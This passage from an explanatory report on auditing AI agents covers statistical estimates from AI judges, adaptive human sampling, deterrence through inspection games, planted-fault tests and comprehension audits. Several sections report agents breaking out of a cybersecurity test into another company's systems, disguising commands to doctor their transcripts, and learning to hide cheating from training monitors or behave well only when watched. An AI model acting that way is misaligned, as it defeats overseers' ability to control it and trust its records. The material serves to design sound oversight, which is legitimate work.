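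The estimate is more precise because the AI judge and the people agree on most cases. Its 95% margin is about 2.1 points either way, compared with 2.8 for the 500 human labels alone. Without the judge, people would need to label nearly 900 actions to get the same margin. But if the judge had labelled 8% of actions harmful at random, the margin would be 3.7 points, and the owner would do better to use the human labels alone.

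The same 500 labels give a much less precise estimate of the judge's miss rate. The judge missed 24 of the 60 harmful actions, or 40%, but with only 60 cases the true rate could be from about 29% to 53%. An organisation that cares about misses has to choose its sample size based on how many harmful actions it expects the sample to contain.

Very small human samples are unreliable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that the correction can do worse than ordinary statistics when labels are very scarce, and the paper's own software requires at least 15 labels. The result also only estimates what the labellers would say about all the cases. If tired labellers pass most harmful actions, the correction will reproduce their leniency.

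### Stopping when the answer is clear

In practice, people watch the results come in and stop when the estimate looks precise enough. That invalidates an ordinary 95% interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true value when the sample size is chosen in advance. Someone who checks the estimate after every label has many chances to stop on a misleading result.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that allows continuous checking. One or more AI judges assess each case as it arrives. The software then sets the probability that a person will also label the case, and a random draw decides whether they do. If a person labels a case that had a 10% chance of selection, it counts ten times, because it also stands in for nine similar cases that nobody labelled. These weights keep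 the estimate unbiased even though people label some kinds of case more often than others.

The software is more likely to send a case to a person when its human label is hard to predict. For a yes-or-no label, it sets the selection probability in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted chance of a yes. A case with p = 50% is therefore about five times as likely to be selected as one with p = 1%. Every case has a minimum chance of selection, so the sample can still include cases where the judges are confident but wrong.

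The method builds an interval that remains valid at every moment by betting against each possible value of the true rate. If a value is correct, the bets against it are fair, and a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20. The method rules out a value once the bets against it have multiplied the stake that much. The remaining values form the interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true rate throughout the process.

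This guarantee depends on drawing cases at random and knowing each case's selection probability. It holds even if the AI judges are inaccurate, poorly calibrated or dependent on one another, which is valuable when judges share errors, as the nine in Kohli's study did. With bad judges, the interval narrows more slowly and the owner needs more human labels, but the interval is still valid.

On data from Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels on average to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. An ordinary 95% interval of that width needs a sample of about 385, fixed in advance, so being able to stop at any time takes more than twice as many labels. The guarantee also assumes that all cases come from the same unchanging source, so the agent's owner has to start again after an update.

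### Deterring misconduct

Checks can also change behaviour. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and size of the punishment. Economists call the contest between an inspector and a possible offender an inspection game.

Suppose an agent earns R for work that passes as honest. Misconduct brings an extra gain G, and an audit that exposes it costs the agent a penalty L. If an audit happens with probability p and always exposes misconduct, honest work earns R and misconduct earns R + G − pL on average. Honesty therefore pays better if

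p > G / L.

If misconduct brings a gain of 1 and a penalty of 20 when caught, auditing just over 5% of the work is enough to deter it. If audits catch only half of all misconduct, the rate has to exceed 10%. If they also wrongly flag 10% of honest work, it has to exceed 12.5%, because honest work then risks punishment too. With auditors as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the rate would have to be 37%. If the penalty were only 5, those auditors could examine everything and still fail to deter misconduct, since the expected penalty would be 0.136 × 5 = 0.68, less than the gain of 1.

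The number of checks needed to deter misconduct depends on incentives, not on how rare misconduct is. Someone must also make sure the auditors keep doing the checks, so deterrence takes more effort than the number of checks alone suggests.

### Auditors who slacken

If an auditor gains 10 for each offence caught and loses 1 for each audit, auditing is worthwhile only while more than 10% of the work is bad. Below that rate, the auditor does better by stopping, and misconduct then benefits the agent again. The only equilibrium in this example has the agent misbehaving 10% of the time and the auditor checking 5% of the work.

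Doubling the agent's penalty to 40 halves the audit rate at this balance point to 2.5%, because less auditing is enough to keep the agent indifferent between honesty and cheating. The misconduct rate stays at 10%. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 10 to 100 cuts misconduct to 1%. In training, the two models may never settle at the balance point. Each adjusts gradually to the other, so periods of good behaviour and light auditing can alternate with periods of misconduct.

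Agarwal and colleagues propose changing the rewards as the models adapt. In their experiment, one small language model wrote code or declined, and another tried to write a test that would expose a fault in the code. A controller regularly chose among eight sets of rewards for the two models. The share of problems that got a wrong solution fell from 62% to 29%, but stayed near 60% under fixed rewards. On a separate set of problems, the share was 57%, compared with 84% under a simple fixed reward, but the model also declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall. Each method had only one training run, so the results show that the idea can work but don't establish how reliably it does.

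A simpler safeguard takes part of the decision away from the auditor. In another protocol that Agarwal and colleagues describe, every answer the AI auditor flags goes to a more expensive judge, who may be a person. Each unflagged answer also has a fixed probability of going to the judge. The random draw happens after the auditor has decided and is hidden from both models, so an auditor can't keep all the errors from the judge by flagging nothing. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) also recommends random audits, because agents may learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

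Random review at a fixed rate gives every answer some chance of being checked, but the expected penalty for misconduct may still be smaller than the gain. Suppose the rate is 5%, the judge recognises half of the bad answers, and the gain and penalty are again 1 and 20. If the auditor flags nothing, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5, which is less than the gain. If the auditor flags 40% of bad answers and no good ones, the judge sees 43% of the bad ones (the flagged 40% plus 5% of the rest), and the expected penalty rises to 4.3. A competent AI auditor can therefore provide most of the deterrence, and the random checks are still needed to show whether it remains competent.

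### Penalties that teach concealment

A penalty can change an AI system's behaviour during training, when a lower reward makes the punished behaviour less likely. After deployment, a critical audit report has no such effect on a model whose weights no longer change. The model's owner can still take away permissions, as Meta does when it withdraws automatic approval from a runbook that has caused incidents. This protects the code whether or not the agent understands the loss. If the owner neither trains the model on the audit's findings nor restricts its permissions, the audit provides only information.

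An agent that expects an audit may try to defeat it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents wrongly believed the test's scorer would audit their transcripts, and they discussed ways to doctor the record. They disguised some commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined, although OpenAI reports that no attempt it saw affected the logs its monitors read.

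Hochberg uses a mathematical model to work out when penalties during training encourage an agent to hide its cheating. Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 to the agent, cheating subtracts 0.05, and hiding the cheating subtracts another 0.05. A monitor catches 90% of open cheating but only 30% of hidden cheating, and an agent that gets caught loses the reward. Open cheating is then worth 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05 on average, and hidden cheating is worth 0.60. If the effort of honest work subtracts 0.2, honest work is worth 0.80 on a task the agent can solve and nothing on an impossible one. The penalty therefore restores honesty on solvable tasks but leads to hidden cheating on impossible ones. In this example, the agent cheats and hides it whenever it thinks a task is more than 25% likely to be impossible.

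The monitor would have to catch more than 90% of hidden cheating on impossible tasks to stop it. Adding a penalty on top of the lost reward can also stop it, provided the monitor flags hidden cheating more often than honest work. But the size of the penalty needed depends on how much hidden cheating the monitor catches, which can't be measured from its flags alone.

Hochberg finds two changes that can remove the advantage of concealment. Developers can fix the flaw that makes cheating worthwhile, or reward the agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible and check some of those reports. In the example, a reward of 0.7 for such a report would exceed the 0.60 from hidden cheating. After the July incident, OpenAI announced that it would reward models for identifying broken tasks. It also leaves training rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a sample, so that training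 doesn't teach models to evade those monitors.

Checks that feed into training therefore become less trustworthy as measurements, so an organisation that wants checks for both purposes needs two separate sets. Hochberg suggests comparing the training monitor with an independent one that has no influence on training or on the choice of model. If the training monitor's flags fall by half but the independent monitor finds as much cheating as before, the model has probably learned to hide it from the training monitor. Random human checks could serve as the independent monitor if people catch hidden cheating more often than the training monitor does. The sample would have to be large, because hidden cheating that is half as common takes at least twice as many checks to measure.

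### Planted errors

Random checks are inefficient for measuring the miss rate on rare faults, because almost all the cases checked are harmless. If one transcript in 100,000 is serious, finding 100 serious ones takes about 10 million random reads. Planting 100 known faults avoids that search. If reviewers catch 90 of them, the 95% interval for their catch rate on faults of that kind is roughly 83% to 94%.

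Airports have used this method for years through threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Security officers almost never see a real bomb, so the planted images give them feedback they would otherwise lack. The images also make threats less rare, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are very rare. At many airports under EU rules, officers who catch too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

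At the European airport in the study, officers caught 88% of planted threats. Fifty-one officers then rated 600 of the images for realism and judged that 34% of planted threats looked artificial or implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If officers caught all of those, they caught only 82% of the realistic ones. Of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray, 65% looked artificial or implausible, compared with 8% of those projected onto bags.

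A testing programme also needs someone to collect and use the results. The US government's audit office, GAO, found that some airports did not report their results between 2009 and 2014, and that officials did not systematically look for national trends. The agency responsible also judged the pass rates unreliable for one of its covert tests, in which actors tried to get through security.

Clinical laboratories face similar tests. Pistillo and colleagues note that US laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows alongside real patients' samples. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires some people who fail a test on examining cervical smears to score at least 90% on 20 slides before they resume. A laboratory that doesn't enforce this rule can lose its certificate for the work and its payments from public health insurance. But a 20-slide test is rough,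 because somebody who reads 80% of slides correctly will pass about one time in five if each slide counts equally.

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report the results of a planted-fault test, and suggest faults such as a code change with a hidden back door. They also propose giving senior staff deliberately flawed recommendations from agents and recording how often the staff overrule them, to show whether the people who approve major decisions are forming their own judgment. They warn that such tests probably overstate real performance, because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

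The kind of faults planted in a test matters as much as their number. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the reviewers together found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. If Litvak had only inserted mistakes, the reviewers together would have appeared to miss nothing. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

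Faults that reviewers can spot by reading may also be easier to catch than those they have to investigate. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) planted eight faults in an AI's data analysis and gave it to 20 people to review. Five were visible in the text, while the other three showed up only when a reviewer checked a claim against the evidence. An organisation that plants both kinds can learn whether its reviewers check claims against the evidence.

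Planted errors measure how well reviewers catch known kinds of fault. Random checks of real work are still necessary to measure how often real faults occur and to find unknown kinds.

### Questioning the people responsible

A person can approve an agent's work without understanding it, and checking the work may not reveal that. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing people's understanding directly. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research at an AI company, such as a new training method, and question the researchers responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The researchers could use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions.

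At least one person would have to show a thorough understanding of each important part of the design, the software and the process behind it. Nobody would have to explain model behavior that the field doesn't understand. The auditors would give little notice, so the team couldn't learn the answers just beforehand. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team fixed the problem. A department that failed repeatedly could lose its authority to release anything.

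Bodkin and colleagues can accept a small sample because they want to detect a general loss of understanding. If teams would fail 25% of all audits, 17 random audits over three months have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. These audits would take only about 26 hours of meetings, plus the auditors' preparation. If teams would fail only 5%, the same chance of finding a failure requires 90 audits, and the auditors would have to look for warning signs instead of relying on chance. Even if teams passed all 17 audits, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 16%.

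No AI company has yet published results from such audits. They also test only whether a team understands its work, and a team may understand its work perfectly and still have made a dangerous choice. But the audits could discourage careless approval. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

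### Putting checks where the stakes are

Checking actions at random, each with the same chance, is the simplest way to measure an overall error rate, but it is a poor way to prevent harm. Suppose agents take 99,000 routine actions and 1,000 high-stakes ones in a month, and 1% of each kind are bad. A bad routine action does 1 unit of harm, and a bad high-stakes action does 100. People can check 1,000 of the month's actions before they take effect, and they catch every bad one they check.

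| Checks of routine actions | Checks of high-stakes actions | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 990 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 | 900 | 901 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Using every check on high-stakes actions prevents the most harm, but it leaves nobody to notice if routine actions get worse or if someone has put a dangerous action in the routine group. Keeping 100 checks for routine actions gives up about a tenth of the benefit but can reveal a large rise in their error rate. If the owner investigates whenever four or more of the 100 are bad, there will be a false alarm in about 2% of months while the error rate stays at its usual 1%. If the rate rises to 5%, the owner will investigate in about 74% of months. To estimate the overall error rate from this uneven sample, the owner has to weight each result by the number of actions it represents, which is 990 for a routine check and about 1.1 for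 a high-stakes check.

US rules for cervical screening require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the cases they have judged negative, including some chosen at random and some from patients at higher risk. The people doing the first reading shouldn't know which cases will get a second look.

The weights depend on someone's estimate of the stakes. If an agent can avoid a check by making an action look routine, it may learn to do so, just as code authors at Meta could split a large change into small ones to lower its risk score. Basing the categories on facts the agent doesn't control, such as which server a command affects, makes this harder.

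### Actions that need a person every time

Sampling can't rule out a disaster that would be unacceptable even once. To be 95% confident that the next N actions will cause less than one disaster on average, an owner must show that the disaster rate is below 1/N. By the rule of three, this takes about 3N checks that find no disaster, or three for every action to be protected. Even when the work is already finished, people have to examine 95% of a batch to be 95% sure that it doesn't contain a single disaster.

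Human checks are impractical for showing that disasters are rare enough when the number of actions is large. Showing that disasters happen in fewer than one in 10 million actions takes 30 million checks that find no disaster. At one minute each, that is 500,000 hours, or roughly 250 years of full-time work. The checkers would also have to recognise every action that would lead to a disaster.

When there are few dangerous actions, a person can approve each one. Suppose a company's agents ask to delete a live customer database 500 times a year, and one request in 5,000 would ruin the company. Without review, a ruinous request would go through about once in ten years. Proving that fewer than one request in 5,000 is ruinous would take 15,000 checks that found none, or 30 years of requests. Reviewing all 500 requests at 20 minutes each would take about 170 hours a year, and a reviewer who caught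 90% of the ruinous ones would reduce the risk to about once in a hundred years.

Requiring a person's approval does little if the person doesn't look carefully. With a reviewer who caught 13.6% of ruinous requests, the company could still expect to be ruined about once in 12 years. It could measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting a few ruinous requests a year that the software would block. If a class of action is too dangerous to check only by sampling and too common for people to review, the company can remove the agents' ability to do it.
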